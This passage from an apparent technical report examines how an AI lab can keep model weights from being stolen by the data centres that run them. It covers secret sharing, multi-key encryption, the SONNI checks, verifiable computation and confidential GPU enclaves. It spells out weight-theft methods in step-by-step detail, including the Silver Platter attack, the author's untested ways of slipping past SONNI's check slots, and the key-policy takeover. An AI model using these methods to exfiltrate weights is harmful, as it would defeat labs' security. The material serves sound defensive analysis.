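Most of these protocols assume that the servers are semi-honest. Li and colleagues note that current systems for transformers resist malicious parties less well, but that if a party refuses to send its data, the computation stops and the data stay private.

A server that sends wrong data can do more damage. In the two-server example, suppose A sends 14 instead of 13 in the seventh row. The servers then get 0 instead of 15. Modulo 16, A's share of the product becomes 3 + 10 = 13 and B's becomes 9 + 12 = 5, so the total is 13 + 5 = 2 instead of the correct 15. The difference, 2 − 15, is 3 modulo 16, which is the weight.

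Neither server sees the total, but the hospital does if this is the network's last layer. A cheating data centre that colludes with the hospital could therefore extract weights even if the second data centre is honest. *Muse* exposed the same weakness in two-party protocols, where the client shifted its own shares.

Malicious-secure protocols add checks that catch such changes. The checks are simpler when most of the servers are honest, meaning that at most one of three cheats. In replicated sharing, every share has copies on two servers. When the servers reveal a number, each receives its missing share from both of the others and stops if the copies differ. The products that a server computes alone have no second copy, so the protocol must check them separately, for example against spare random triples.

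Three-server protocols of this kind have existed for years. Nguyen and colleagues mention SecureNN, which offers guarantees against both semi-honest and malicious servers for image networks. With only two servers there is no honest majority, so they need secret tags like those in *Muse*. Ma and colleagues point to SHARK (2025), which combines function secret sharing with security against cheating.

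These checks are worth the overhead for the lab because they stop one dishonest operator from attacking the model through a client. They do not stop two operators who follow the protocol and share their information afterwards.

### Finding operators who won't collude

If data centre A sends its 11 to B, B can add its own 8 to get the weight. B can recover every other weight the same way. If each share takes up eight bytes, A's half of a trillion-weight model is eight terabytes, which would cross a ten-gigabit link in under two hours. Neither operator has to change the program or send a false message, so the lab would have nothing to detect.

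The table shows who could obtain readable weights under each scheme, assuming that everyone follows the protocol.

| Scheme | Where the weights are | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|
| Two keys, by Chen and colleagues | One server, encrypted under the lab's key | Only the lab |
| One key in an enclave, by Liu and Zhang | One server, encrypted under the enclave's key | The lab, or anyone who breaks the enclave |
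| *PRICE*, by Nguyen and colleagues | Gateway and cloud, unencrypted | Each reads its own part |
| Two servers with Beaver triples | Split in two | Both servers together, or either one with the maker of the triples |
| Three servers with replicated sharing | Split in three, two shares each | Any two servers |
| Seven servers, two numbers per polynomial, by Zhang and colleagues | Split in seven | Any four servers |
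| *FuseFSS* in its standard form | Public | Everyone |

If the shares never change, an intruder could copy A's share this year and B's next year, then combine them. The lab can prevent this by refreshing the shares from time to time. For example, working modulo 16, adding 5 to A's share and subtracting 5 from B's turns 11 and 8 into 0 and 3. The new shares still add up to 3, but A's old 11 and B's new 3 add up to 14. Refreshing doesn't help if the operators ever collude and pool their current shares.

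The two companies must be independent in more than name. Firms that rent space in the same building have the same guards, and if they use the same software, a single bug can let one intruder into both. A government might order both to hand over their shares of the model if both fall under its laws. The lab's best candidates may be fierce competitors in different countries, but each would have a motive to copy the model, and either could offer to split the gains with the other.

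The lab could run one of the two servers itself, since it has no reason to steal its own model. But with Beaver triples, each server multiplies matrices as large as the originals, and more than once per layer. A lab with enough machines to do that could run the model on them instead.

Keeping the servers independent also slows the computation. The servers exchange messages at every layer, which takes longer when they are far apart than when they share a building. Zhang and colleagues found that communication caused especially long delays over wide-area networks when they ran the earlier protocol on deeper models. Nguyen and colleagues cite the difficulty of spreading trust and coordinating separate servers as a reason to prefer encryption.

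Once the lab has handed out the shares, the operators can cooperate to answer as many queries as they like without the lab's help and without reconstructing the weights. With multi-key encryption, the lab must help decrypt every answer, so it can stop the model at any time by refusing.

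## What can a server steal from an encrypted model by breaking the protocol?

Multi-key encryption keeps the lab's weights unreadable in the rented data centre, but the lab must help decrypt every answer and cannot see what it is decrypting. *SONNI*, an April 2025 paper by Luke Sperling and Sandeep Kulkarni of Michigan State University, showed how a data centre could exploit this without breaking the encryption. The data centre sends back the encrypted weights in place of the encrypted answer, and the lab helps decrypt them.

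### The Silver Platter attack

In the toy version of the protocol, the lab's key is 3, the hospital's key is 7, and everyone keeps only the last two digits. The lab has encrypted the weight 2 as (39, 21, 0). A hospital that is working with the data centre sends in a scan, and the theft goes like this:

1. The data centre ignores the scan and takes the encrypted weight, (39, 21, 0).
2. It disguises the weight by adding two encryptions of zero, (10, 30, 0) and (65, 0, 5), which anyone can make from the public keys. The sum is (14, 51, 5), which is still an encryption of 2.
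3. It sends 51 to the lab and 5 to the hospital, as if they came from a finished diagnosis.
4. The lab computes 51 × 3 and sends 53 to the hospital. The hospital computes 5 × 7 = 35.
5. The hospital adds 14, 53 and 35 and gets 102, which is 2.

In an honest run, the lab would have received 39 instead of 51. Both numbers look random, so the lab cannot tell the difference. Sperling and Kulkarni call this the Silver Platter attack because the thief gets the exact weights with little effort and can repeat the theft indefinitely.

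A real ciphertext has thousands of slots, each holding one number. With 32,768 slots per ciphertext, a trillion weights would fill about 30 million ciphertexts. A language model needs at least one decryption for every token it writes, so the data centre could hide the whole model in about 30,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. Before decrypting, the lab could slow the theft by multiplying by zero every slot that an honest answer leaves empty. A network that recognises handwritten digits would then leak ten numbers per query instead of thousands.

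To steal weights this way, the data centre needs a colluding client or a client account of its own, because the lab sends its partial decryption to the client. The lab has to send its 53 straight to the hospital over a connection the data centre cannot read. If the number went back through the data centre, the operator could leave out the hospital's part of the disguise and finish the decryption alone, because decrypting a stolen weight needs only the lab's key.

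The multi-key protocol's security proof is correct, but it covers only a server that follows the protocol. A server that deviates in one step can get everything. Keeping the weights secret therefore requires integrity, meaning that the lab decrypts only what an honest computation would have produced. Sperling and Kulkarni make the same criticism of threshold encryption, in which a minimum number of key holders decrypt together without checking what they decrypt. Liu and Zhang's single-key design has the same gap unless its enclave checks where a ciphertext came from before decrypting it for the hospital.

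### Why the lab cannot look at the answer

The lab could guard against this by decrypting the result and passing it on only if it resembles a diagnosis, but the lab would then see the hospital's private data. An output can sometimes reveal the input as well. Sperling and Kulkarni cite work that reconstructed face images from the lists of numbers that a face recognition network produces.

Letting the lab look would also allow the same attack in reverse. A data centre working with the lab could return the encrypted scan instead of the diagnosis, and the lab would read the scan. Looking also wouldn't help much against a careful thief, because the lab doesn't know the scan and can only judge whether the numbers are plausible.

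### SONNI's hidden checks

SONNI has the data centre do a second computation, whose answer the lab already knows, in the same ciphertext as the real one. The data centre doesn't know which slots belong to which computation.

1. The hospital encrypts its numbers *x*, leaves some slots at zero, and sends the ciphertext to the lab.
2. The lab puts secret random numbers *y* into the empty slots and shuffles the slots. It arranges its weights in the same order. In the check slots it uses a random function *g* of the same form as the model *f*.
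3. The data centre computes on every slot and returns one ciphertext containing *f*(*x*) and *g*(*y*) in shuffled order.
4. The lab multiplies the result by a mask, a list of random non-zero numbers between −1 and 1. It sends the hospital its partial decryption of the masked result.
5. The hospital finishes the decryption. It rounds the numbers in the check slots, computes a hash of them (a short fingerprint that is hard to reverse) and sends it to the lab.
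6. The lab knows *g*, *y* and the mask, so it can compute the hash that it should receive. If the two match, it sends the hospital the mask, and the hospital divides by it to get *f*(*x*). If they differ, the lab keeps the mask and stops.

Here is a run with one check slot and a model that just multiplies each number by its own weight:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 (check) | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
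| Input | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Weight | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Result | 8 | 35 | 5 | 18 |
| Mask | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Masked result | 4 | 7 | −2 | 9 |

The hospital sends the hash of 7, the lab calculates 5 × 7 × 0.2 = 7, and the hashes match. If the data centre had returned the weights, the check slot would have contained 5 × 0.2 = 1. The lab would have kept the mask, leaving the hospital with weights multiplied by numbers it didn't know.

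The hash protects the hospital from a dishonest lab. If the lab claimed that slots holding the diagnosis were check slots, it would receive only a hash of the masked diagnosis. Rounding before hashing removes the small errors of homomorphic arithmetic. Without it, the hospital's 7 might come out as 7.0001 and produce a completely different hash.

### How likely a theft is to succeed

With *d* slots for data and *m* for checks, Sperling and Kulkarni prove that a server can steal *k* weights with a probability of at most

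(*d* / (*d* + *m*))<sup>*k*</sup> + ε<sub>1</sub> + ε<sub>2</sub>

where ε<sub>1</sub> and ε<sub>2</sub> are the negligible chances of breaking the encryption and the hash. To smuggle out one weight, the server has to overwrite one slot without hitting a check, and it succeeds with probability *d* / (*d* + *m*). A second weight in the same ciphertext is slightly riskier because one safe slot is already in use. The thief's best strategy is therefore to take one weight per query.

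Their main example has 1,024 slots, two of them (0.2%) used for checks, and a small model with 32,768 weights. The chance of stealing the whole model is (1,022 / 1,024)<sup>32,768</sup>, or about 1.5 × 10<sup>−28</sup>. Stealing part of it is much easier, since the server has an even chance of getting about 355 weights before a check fails. If even ten stolen weights would be too many, the lab can use 512 check slots, which reduces the chance of stealing ten to less than one in a thousand but leaves only half of each ciphertext for data.

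The paper's table of probabilities differs slightly from this formula, though not enough to matter in practice. For 32 check slots and 128 stolen weights, the formula gives 0.017 and the table gives 0.011. The table assumes that the thief takes all the weights in a single query, so no slot can be used twice, which lowers the figure to 0.013. The rest of the gap disappears with 33 check slots instead of 32, which looks like a counting slip.

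### What the proof leaves out

SONNI's proof assumes that a cheating server overwrites whole slots and has to guess which ones are safe. No one appears to have published an attack on SONNI, so the objections below are based on the algorithm as written, and nobody has tested them.

The server can pack several stolen weights into one slot. If the weights are 12 and 34, it can compute 100 × 12 + 34 under encryption and return 1,234. How many weights fit depends on how many digits the scheme keeps. With four weights per slot, the server needs 8,192 safe slots instead of 32,768, and the bound for the small model rises from 1.5 × 10<sup>−28</sup> to about one in nine million.

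Rounding is a bigger problem, because it hides small deliberate errors as well as accidental ones. Suppose the hospital rounds to whole numbers, honest errors are around 0.001, and the weights lie between −1 and 1. The data centre does the correct computation and then adds a hundredth of a weight to every slot. The hospital has already sent the same input in an honest run, so it can subtract that answer and recover most of the weights to within about 0.1. A check slot reveals the cheating only if its true value lies within 0.01 of a point where the rounding changes. With two check slots, this happens in less than 2% of queries. The thieves could cover all 32,768 weights in 33 queries, with a better than even chance of never failing a check. Their copies would be rough, but they could improve them by repeating the queries.

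The server can also treat the check slots differently without knowing where they are. Cheon and Jang (2025), in *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption*, did this to other schemes that hide check values among the data. One of them, replication encoding, repeats the client's number in some slots and puts secret check values in the rest. The attack extracts this arrangement in encrypted form, which the server never reads, and uses it to forge the output. The forgery always passes the check when the encryption allows unlimited computation, and the attack's running time grows in proportion to the size of the problem. Cheon and Jang also forged results in a related scheme whose designers had proposed settings for 80-bit security, meaning about 2<sup>80</sup> attempts to break it. They showed that those settings give at most 10 bits, or about a thousand attempts.

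Against SONNI, a similar attack looks even simpler, because the colluding hospital chooses the data. Suppose that the lab draws its check values from between −1 and 1, and the hospital enters 1,000 everywhere:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 (check) | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted input | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Input divided by 1,000 | 1 | 0.0005 | 1 | 1 |
| Encrypted weight | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
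| Product of the last two | 0.7 | 0.0002 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

The data centre adds the last row to the honest result. Every data slot now contains a full weight, while the check slot has changed by 0.0002 and almost always rounds to the same number as before. The attack needs one extra multiplication between ciphertexts and takes a weight from every data slot at once.

The lab could draw its check values from a much wider range, which would force the server to use a sharper test with more multiplications. It could also choose settings that allow no more multiplications than an honest run needs. This limit would work for a shallow network, but a deep one needs bootstrapping, and a server that can bootstrap can do any number of multiplications.

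The mask and the hash also leak a little. The lab sends the masked result before it checks anything, so a hospital that fails the check still has every stolen weight multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. From these products, it can tell which weights are zero and the minimum size of each of the others. The hash doesn't protect an answer that is easy to guess. If a dishonest lab points to slots that hold a yes-or-no diagnosis, it can compute the hash for both possible answers, using the mask it chose, and see which one matches.

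### Limits that the designers acknowledge

Sperling and Kulkarni state that SONNI does not support computations that rotate a ciphertext. This rules out the diagonal method for multiplying by a matrix, which most fast encrypted inference depends on. The shuffling also uses up some of the multiplications a ciphertext allows. They report probabilities and the share of slots lost to checks, but no running times. Their example model is a single projection matrix, which is far simpler than a deep network.

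When a check fails, the lab knows that someone cheated but not whether it was the data centre or the hospital. Sperling and Kulkarni leave open the problem of identifying the cheater, which matters because a dishonest client could get an honest data centre blacklisted. They expect the fear of losing the lab's business, or of legal action, to deter the data centre. But a data centre could cheat through throwaway client accounts, so that the blame falls on those accounts. If it overwrote half the slots in a query with two check slots, it would have a one-in-four chance of missing both checks and obtaining 512 weights. It would need about 256 attempts to get the whole small model. To catch this, the lab would have to notice that nearly 200 failures from different customers all involved the same data centre.

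The multi-key protocol already required the lab to stay online, and SONNI gives it more work. For each query, the lab must shuffle the client's data, mask the result and compare the hashes. It must also reshuffle and re-encrypt its weights and send them to the data centre, because reusing the same order is unsafe once a client learns which slots are checks. For a trillion-weight model, sending the 340 terabytes of encrypted weights over a ten-gigabit link would take more than three days per query.

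### Checks that protect the client

Other work on cheating servers mostly protects the client. In Fusion, a 2022 protocol by Dong and colleagues, the client makes *B* copies of each of its *R* questions, adds *T* public examples with known answers, and shuffles them. It accepts the results only if accuracy on the public examples is high enough and all copies of each question get the same answer. To cheat on one question, the server has to pick out exactly its *B* copies from the shuffled batch. With one question, two copies and two public examples, it would have to guess the right pair out of six possible pairs. In general, its chance of success is at most *R* divided by the number of ways to choose *B* items from *RB* + *T*.

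For 1,845 speech samples, using five copies of each and 100 public examples brings the chance of undetected cheating below one in a trillion. Each query then takes about five runs of the underlying protocol. Fusion was still 48 times as fast as LevioSA, an earlier protocol that stays secure when a party cheats, and sent 31 times less data, partly because it could build on a very efficient semi-honest protocol. With ResNet50, a standard image network, it took 8.7 minutes and 10.1 gigabytes per image over a slow connection when the client classified 512 images. With only eight images, it took 34 minutes per image.

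Fusion doesn't hide the model from the server, and a lab that runs its encrypted model on rented machines couldn't protect the weights just by adopting Fusion's client-side checks. A data centre trying to steal the model would cheat only on queries from an accomplice, who has no reason to report it, and every honest client's checks would pass. To protect the weights, the lab itself has to check every ciphertext that it helps decrypt.

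Correct answers are also weak evidence that a server followed the protocol. *Conan* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a server could steal a client's data in designs like Fusion and still pass every test. In some of the underlying protocols, the server prepares a garbled circuit that should return the value of *f* minus a random number from the client. A cheating server builds a circuit that ignores the random number, so it sees the value itself. It then computes the correct final answer without encryption, sets the last layer's weights to zero, and adds the answer to its own share, so the client still receives a correct result.

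Conan prevents this by making the server, which again knows the weights, commit to one set of them at the start. The server then gives a zero-knowledge proof that this model reaches the promised accuracy, which convinces the client without revealing anything else. During inference, tags on the server's shares reveal any departure from the protocol. On a seven-layer image network, the accuracy proof takes less than 75 seconds and has to run only once, and each query takes 76 seconds over a slow connection. General-purpose protocols against cheating needed up to 163 times as much communication. Chen, Li and colleagues have not yet run Conan on transformers, where a single exponential or division can require thousands of logic gates.

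### Proving the whole computation

Before the lab sends its partial decryption, it needs evidence that the data centre ran the agreed program on the agreed ciphertexts. Verifiable homomorphic encryption combines encrypted computation with such evidence. The proof does not have to hide anything, because a data centre that computes only on ciphertexts has no secrets of its own, but it still takes a great deal of computation. According to *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024), cryptographic proofs can make homomorphic encryption up to ten million times slower. At that rate, Themis's six minutes for a single token would become more than a century. One reason is that the data centre has to translate the whole program into equations for the proof system, which is difficult for steps such as rounding.

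Lighter schemes try to avoid this overhead with hidden check values. Veritas, which includes the replication encoding, has an overhead factor ranging from 1 to two digits, according to *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption*. That overhead is reasonable, but Cheon and Jang's forgeries work against both of its encodings. SONNI's check slots use the same idea.

If the lab knows the weights and can see the numbers that go in and out of a layer, it can check a matrix multiplication with little computation. For example, suppose a small layer has rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). The lab picks two secret random numbers, say 3 and 5, multiplies the first row by 3 and the second by 5, and adds the results to get (6, 18). When a server reports that the input (4, 5) gives (13, 15), the lab calculates 6 × 4 + 18 × 5 = 114 and 3 × 13 + 5 × 15 = 114. If the server had reported (14, 15),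 the second total would have been 117, and the mismatch would have revealed the error. The lab does the matrix work once, in advance, and each later check takes only a few multiplications.

*SLIP-SEC* (2025) gives an integrity check for a related arrangement, in which a trusted machine keeps part of the model and an untrusted machine computes the rest. The untrusted machine could send back wrong values to extract the trusted machine's weights. With the check, the protocol accepts a wrong answer with probability at most *L* / |𝔽|<sup>*k*</sup>, where *L* is the number of layers, |𝔽| is how many different numbers the arithmetic uses, and *k* controls how strict the check is. With 32 layers, about four billion numbers and *k* = 2, that is less than one in 10<sup>17</sup>. But the trusted machine has to take part in every layer, while a lab that uses multi-key encryption wants to take no part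 until the end.

A cruder option is for the lab to repeat some queries itself. Two machines that apply the same homomorphic operations to the same ciphertexts produce identical results, so the lab would detect a substituted ciphertext in any query it repeated. If it repeated one query in a hundred, a data centre that returned 1,000 stolen ciphertexts would have about a 0.004% chance of escaping notice. The lab might discover the theft only afterwards. It would also need a machine that can run the encrypted model, but that machine could be a hundred times slower than the data centre's.

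The evidence that takes the least computation comes from hardware. The lab can refuse to decrypt any result that arrives without an attestation. *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) compares this approach with cryptographic proofs. Enclaves can do rounding and similar steps without translating them into equations, and they can send the most demanding multiplications to ordinary hardware and check the results. Ciphertexts consist of polynomials, and two different polynomials agree at only a few points, so the enclave can test a product at one random point. To check that (2 + 3*z*)(1 + 4*z*) = 2 + 11*z* + 12*z*², it might try *z* = 7. Both sides equal 667, but if the untrusted hardware had returned 10*z* instead of 11*z*, the right side would have been 660.

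Argos, the system in *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks*, uses hardware only to guarantee that the server runs the right program on the right data, not to keep secrets inside the chip. It adds 3% to the running time of homomorphic computation and 8% to that of more complex protocols, and it runs on ordinary processors made since 2008. Researchers have found many ways to read secrets out of enclaves but far fewer ways to forge an attestation. If someone did forge one, the weights in the data centre would still be encrypted, and the operator would need a client's help to read them.

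## Can secure hardware keep the server's owner away from the weights?

Argos needs the hardware only to show that the data centre ran the right program. A lab that also trusts the hardware to keep secrets can use confidential inference, which decrypts the weights inside the chip and does the arithmetic there at almost normal speed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a design for this in June 2025. They assume the attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the host machine, the network and the storage.

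### Unlocking the weights

In their design, the radiology lab's model gets into the rented data centre like this:

1. The lab encrypts the weights and uploads them to the data centre's ordinary storage. It leaves the decryption key with a key service, a program that holds keys and enforces rules about who may use them.
2. The data centre starts an enclave that runs a small program, the loader. The hardware computes a hash of the loader as it starts.
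3. The loader makes a temporary pair of keys, and the hardware signs an attestation that contains the hash and the temporary public key.
4. The loader sends the attestation to the key service. The message has to pass through the operator's software, so the two set up an encrypted connection first.
5. The key service checks the signature and looks for the hash on the lab's list of approved programs. If both are in order, it encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
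6. The loader unlocks the decryption key, copies in the encrypted weights, decrypts them and starts answering queries.

The loader contains no secrets, so it doesn't matter that the operator can read its code, and one loader can run many different models.

The attestation itself is short. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write it as

σ = Sign<sub>*sk*</sub>(Hash(*Code*), nonce)

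where *sk* is a secret key that the hardware protects, and the nonce is a random number that the verifier picks afresh for each request. Anyone with the matching public key can check σ. If a single character of the loader changes, so does the hash. Here is how the scheme deals with some obvious tricks:

| What the operator tries | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Adding a line to the loader that writes the weights to disk | The hash is no longer on the lab's list |
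| Replaying the attestation from last week's honest run | It contains last week's nonce |
| Running the loader on an ordinary machine and writing the attestation by hand | The operator has no chip key to sign with |
| Copying the key service's reply as it passes through the network | Only the enclave has the private half of the temporary key |

The key service also has to refuse enclaves that run in debug mode, which lets the host observe the program as it runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a debug-mode enclave can decrypt the weights, someone can probably decrypt them outside the enclave too.

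### From the processor to the GPU

*eNNclave* puts only a model's last layers in the enclave because Intel's older enclaves had little memory. Newer Intel and AMD processors can isolate a whole virtual machine and encrypt its memory, so model size is much less of a problem. But large models run on GPUs, and the operator can tap the connection between the processor and the GPU.

One option is to attach an ordinary GPU to the protected machine and block everything else from using the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this approach "is not airtight", because the weights cross the connection to the GPU unencrypted. The other option is a GPU with its own protection, which NVIDIA first sold in its Hopper generation, the one that includes the H100.

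NVIDIA publishes only outlines of how this works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out the rest by intercepting the traffic between NVIDIA's software and an H100. When the GPU starts, it checks that NVIDIA signed its firmware, the software built into the device. The protected virtual machine and the GPU then agree on a shared secret, from which they derive keys for everything they send each other. The GPU also signs an attestation of its own, with a key that can be traced to one NVIDIA burned into the chip at the factory, so the lab can check both devices before it releases anything.

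To move the weights to the GPU, the virtual machine encrypts them again and writes them to memory that the host can read. The GPU fetches them from there and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) calls this shared memory a bounce buffer. It also describes a newer method that avoids the buffer by letting the GPU access the virtual machine's memory directly over an encrypted link, which the CPU and GPU must both support.

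The weights are in plaintext in the GPU's own memory. The hardware blocks access from outside, and the memory sits in the same package as the processor. Gu and colleagues exclude attackers who open the package and probe it, because they consider this difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Most of the software that enforces the protection is closed-source. The lab can verify that the firmware came from NVIDIA, but it cannot read the firmware to look for mistakes.

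A large model also needs several GPUs, which exchange activations constantly. For eight H100s, NVIDIA offers a mode that puts the GPUs and their switches into one confidential machine but leaves the links between the GPUs unencrypted for speed. Its Blackwell generation encrypts those links for up to eight GPUs. Eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, so a trillion-weight model would fit at one byte per weight but not at two. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection for a whole rack with the newer Vera Rubin system, which would remove the eight-GPU limit.

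### Who checks the loader

A matching hash shows the lab which program is running, but somebody has to read the source code to find out whether that program leaks the weights. The lab will want to check that the loader never sends the weights anywhere, and the hospital will want to check the same for its scans. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that all parties be able to audit the code.

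Reading the source isn't enough, because the hash is computed from the compiled program. If the data centre did the compiling, it could add a function that isn't in the source, and the hospital would have the same worry if the lab did it. The neatest solution is a reproducible build, which turns the same source into exactly the same file every time. The data centre, the lab and the hospital can then each compile the loader and compare hashes, and any addition would show up as a mismatch. Every step has to be reproducible, including the packaging of the finished enclave, because even a different timestamp in the file would change the hash.

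If that isn't practical, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with the source, or rely on a loader that an outside group has already built and vetted. The tools need checking too. At a security conference in 2016, researchers showed that some utilities for building Intel enclaves were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them with malicious versions.

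Suppose the lab finds a bug in its loader that lets a crafted scan take over the program. It fixes the bug and approves the new version. The data centre can still start the old version in a genuine enclave, get a genuine attestation and then exploit the bug. To prevent this, the lab must take the old hash off its list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

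Because the lab approves the loader, it can have the loader accept questions only from approved customers. The lab gives up this control when it splits the weights between data centres.

### Where to keep the key

The most convenient place for the key service is the cloud that runs the model. Cloud providers sell key services, and some of these can check enclave attestations without any extra work by the lab. But the rule that only the enclave may decrypt is a setting in an account, and somebody can change it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the attack for a lab on Amazon's cloud:

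1. The thief takes over the lab's administrator account, for example with a phishing email.
2. The thief finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and looks up which key protects them.
3. The thief edits the key's policy and adds their own name to the list of permitted users.
4. The thief asks the key service to decrypt the weights, and it does.

The enclave plays no part in this, so its security makes no difference. The cloud operator doesn't need the lab's password, since it runs the key service and has physical access to the machines. A lab that rents a data centre and fears its operator gains very little from an enclave whose key that operator holds.

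The lab can instead run the key service on its own machine, so that the operator can't change the rules. Building a secure key service is hard, though, and the lab also has to connect it to the data centre over an outside network. The code that verifies attestations needs particular care, because an error there could release the key to a fake enclave. NVIDIA notes that attestation typically happens once, at start-up. Unlike with multi-key encryption, the lab therefore doesn't have to help with every answer, but it also can't stop a running model by refusing to help.

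The last option is to keep the key inside the enclave, which creates it and never releases it. The lab's staff can't leak a key they have never had, and according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this arrangement. But some enclaves have no permanent storage and lose their data when they stop. The lab can keep one running to hold the key. If that enclave crashes and no other has the key, the encrypted copy of the model can no longer be decrypted.

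The lab should log each use of the key service, wherever it runs. For a very dangerous model, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service off except when an enclave needs to load the weights.

The operator already has the whole encrypted model on its own disks, so it needs only the key, which is typically 32 bytes long. A cap on outgoing traffic doesn't help against an operator who controls the network. The lab could write a cap into the loader, where the operator can't alter it without changing the hash, but a thief who obtains the key or reads the enclave's memory doesn't need to send anything through the loader. The operator could also keep the encrypted file for years and wait for a flaw in the encryption or the key service.

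### What it does to speed

NVIDIA reported in July 2026 that its Blackwell GPUs reach "up to 98%" of normal inference performance with confidential computing switched on. It tested Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, under fourteen combinations of load and prompt length. Throughput, measured in tokens generated per second, fell by 1.0% to 7.5%. Only two combinations reached 98% of normal throughput, and the average was about 96%.

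Independent tests roughly agree, provided someone has tuned the software. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same servers with protection on and off. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, but they publish bad results as well as good ones. With a model of 229 billion weights on eight B200s, protection reduced performance by about 3% for answers of 2,048 tokens and 14% for answers of 256 tokens. The GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while they read the prompt and much less while they write, so a long answer spreads the delay over more tokens. A service that returns brief diagnoses would be closer to the 14% loss.

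The slowdown depends more on the software than on the chip. The GPU does its arithmetic at full speed, but sending each instruction from the processor through an encrypted channel adds about 12 microseconds. vLLM, a popular inference program, sends about 185 instructions for each round of tokens, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a round that normally took 4.51. SGLang, another inference program, lost 34% to 39% of its performance as shipped, because protection forced it to wait while each new token was copied back to the processor. With a patch that moves this copying into the background, the loss on a single GPU fell below 1%. NVIDIA's own tests used the same kind of patch, so a lab that installs standard software shouldn't expect NVIDIA's results.

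The older H100 did worse in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), in which Wang, Waqas and Smith of Anonym, part of Mozilla, tested it on Google's cloud. Users waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token. Throughput fell 15% for a small model and 17% for a larger one, measured against normal speed as in the other tests. The paper gives these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower, protected speed. Wang and colleagues did not trace the cause of the slowdown, and they suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity.

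| Test | Hardware | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, patched software | Blackwell Ultra server | 1.0% to 7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, patched software, long answers | Eight B200s | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, patched software, short answers | Eight B200s | 14% |
| Asad and Grunseid, software as shipped | One B200 | 34% to 39% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 15% and 17% |

Even the worst of these is tiny compared with the 12,000-fold slowdown of running an encrypted prompt through Llama-3-8B. The tests leave out models too big for one server, the case that matters most to a leading lab. Protection blocks the shortcut that lets GPUs in different machines exchange data directly. Asad and Grunseid expect this to make multi-server set-ups harder, though they didn't measure by how much. The tests also took the security of the hardware as given, and Wang and colleagues ran theirs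 with Secure Boot, one of the checks on start-up software, turned off.

### Who protects weights this way

Companies mostly advertise confidential inference to people worried about their own data. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) describes a way to store users' information in the cloud while keeping it private. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* (Kerner, 2026) reports a similar offer from the Canadian lab Cohere, which says that neither it nor the cloud provider can read what customers send. Cohere plans to publish its serving software so that auditors can check this.

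Apple is closer to the radiology lab's position, because it has begun to run its own models on Google's servers. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026), the servers combine protected Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, and Apple keeps a verifiable ledger of every Google machine involved to guard against tampering before the hardware arrives. These protections should also make it harder for Google to copy Apple's weights, but Apple's stated purpose is to protect users.

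*Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that Google has previewed rentable virtual machines with protected Blackwell GPUs that help safeguard "prompts, AI models and data". According to *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026), Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in August 2026 behind a cryptographic barrier meant to hide both the model's weights and the test questions. This suits evaluations, because the evaluator wants to keep the questions from the lab and the lab wants to keep the model from the evaluator. Flash Lite is a small, older model, though, so Google risked less than it would have with its best model.

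The hardest case for a lab is a leading model on the customer's own premises, where the customer runs the server. Google already sells Gemini this way. *Google localises Gemini AI for regulated sectors, expands enterprise push in India* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that Indian companies can run the model entirely within their own infrastructure, and that the supporting services need no connection to the public internet. IT-Online says the product's hardware protects prompts and fine-tuning data, but doesn't mention weights. A site without an internet connection can't reach a key service at the lab in the usual way, so if the weights are encrypted there, the key service presumably has to be on the customer's site or in the enclave.

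NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, from March 2026, states the threat more directly, naming theft by the infrastructure's owner as the biggest risk for companies that supply models. Like Pattern Labs and Anthropic's, its blueprint uses a key broker that releases the decryption key only after a successful attestation. The blueprint doesn't cover bugs in the application or connections between applications, and it doesn't prevent the customer from switching the model off.

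In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard for this situation, the Weight Custody Manifest. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says it "protects the model from the customer". The lab signs a list of conditions that a machine must meet before it can decrypt the weights. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the machine requests a single-use challenge from a key broker, and the attestation binds the challenge to that launch. The broker also checks the hardware's certificates for revocation. The lab can withdraw access later, but this can't recover a copy already taken out of the enclave.

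The standard is still a developer preview. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public version is much less convincing because it runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary program, with made-up attestations and a placeholder key. All 91 of its tests pass, but they check only the protocol's logic and skip the GPU's signatures.

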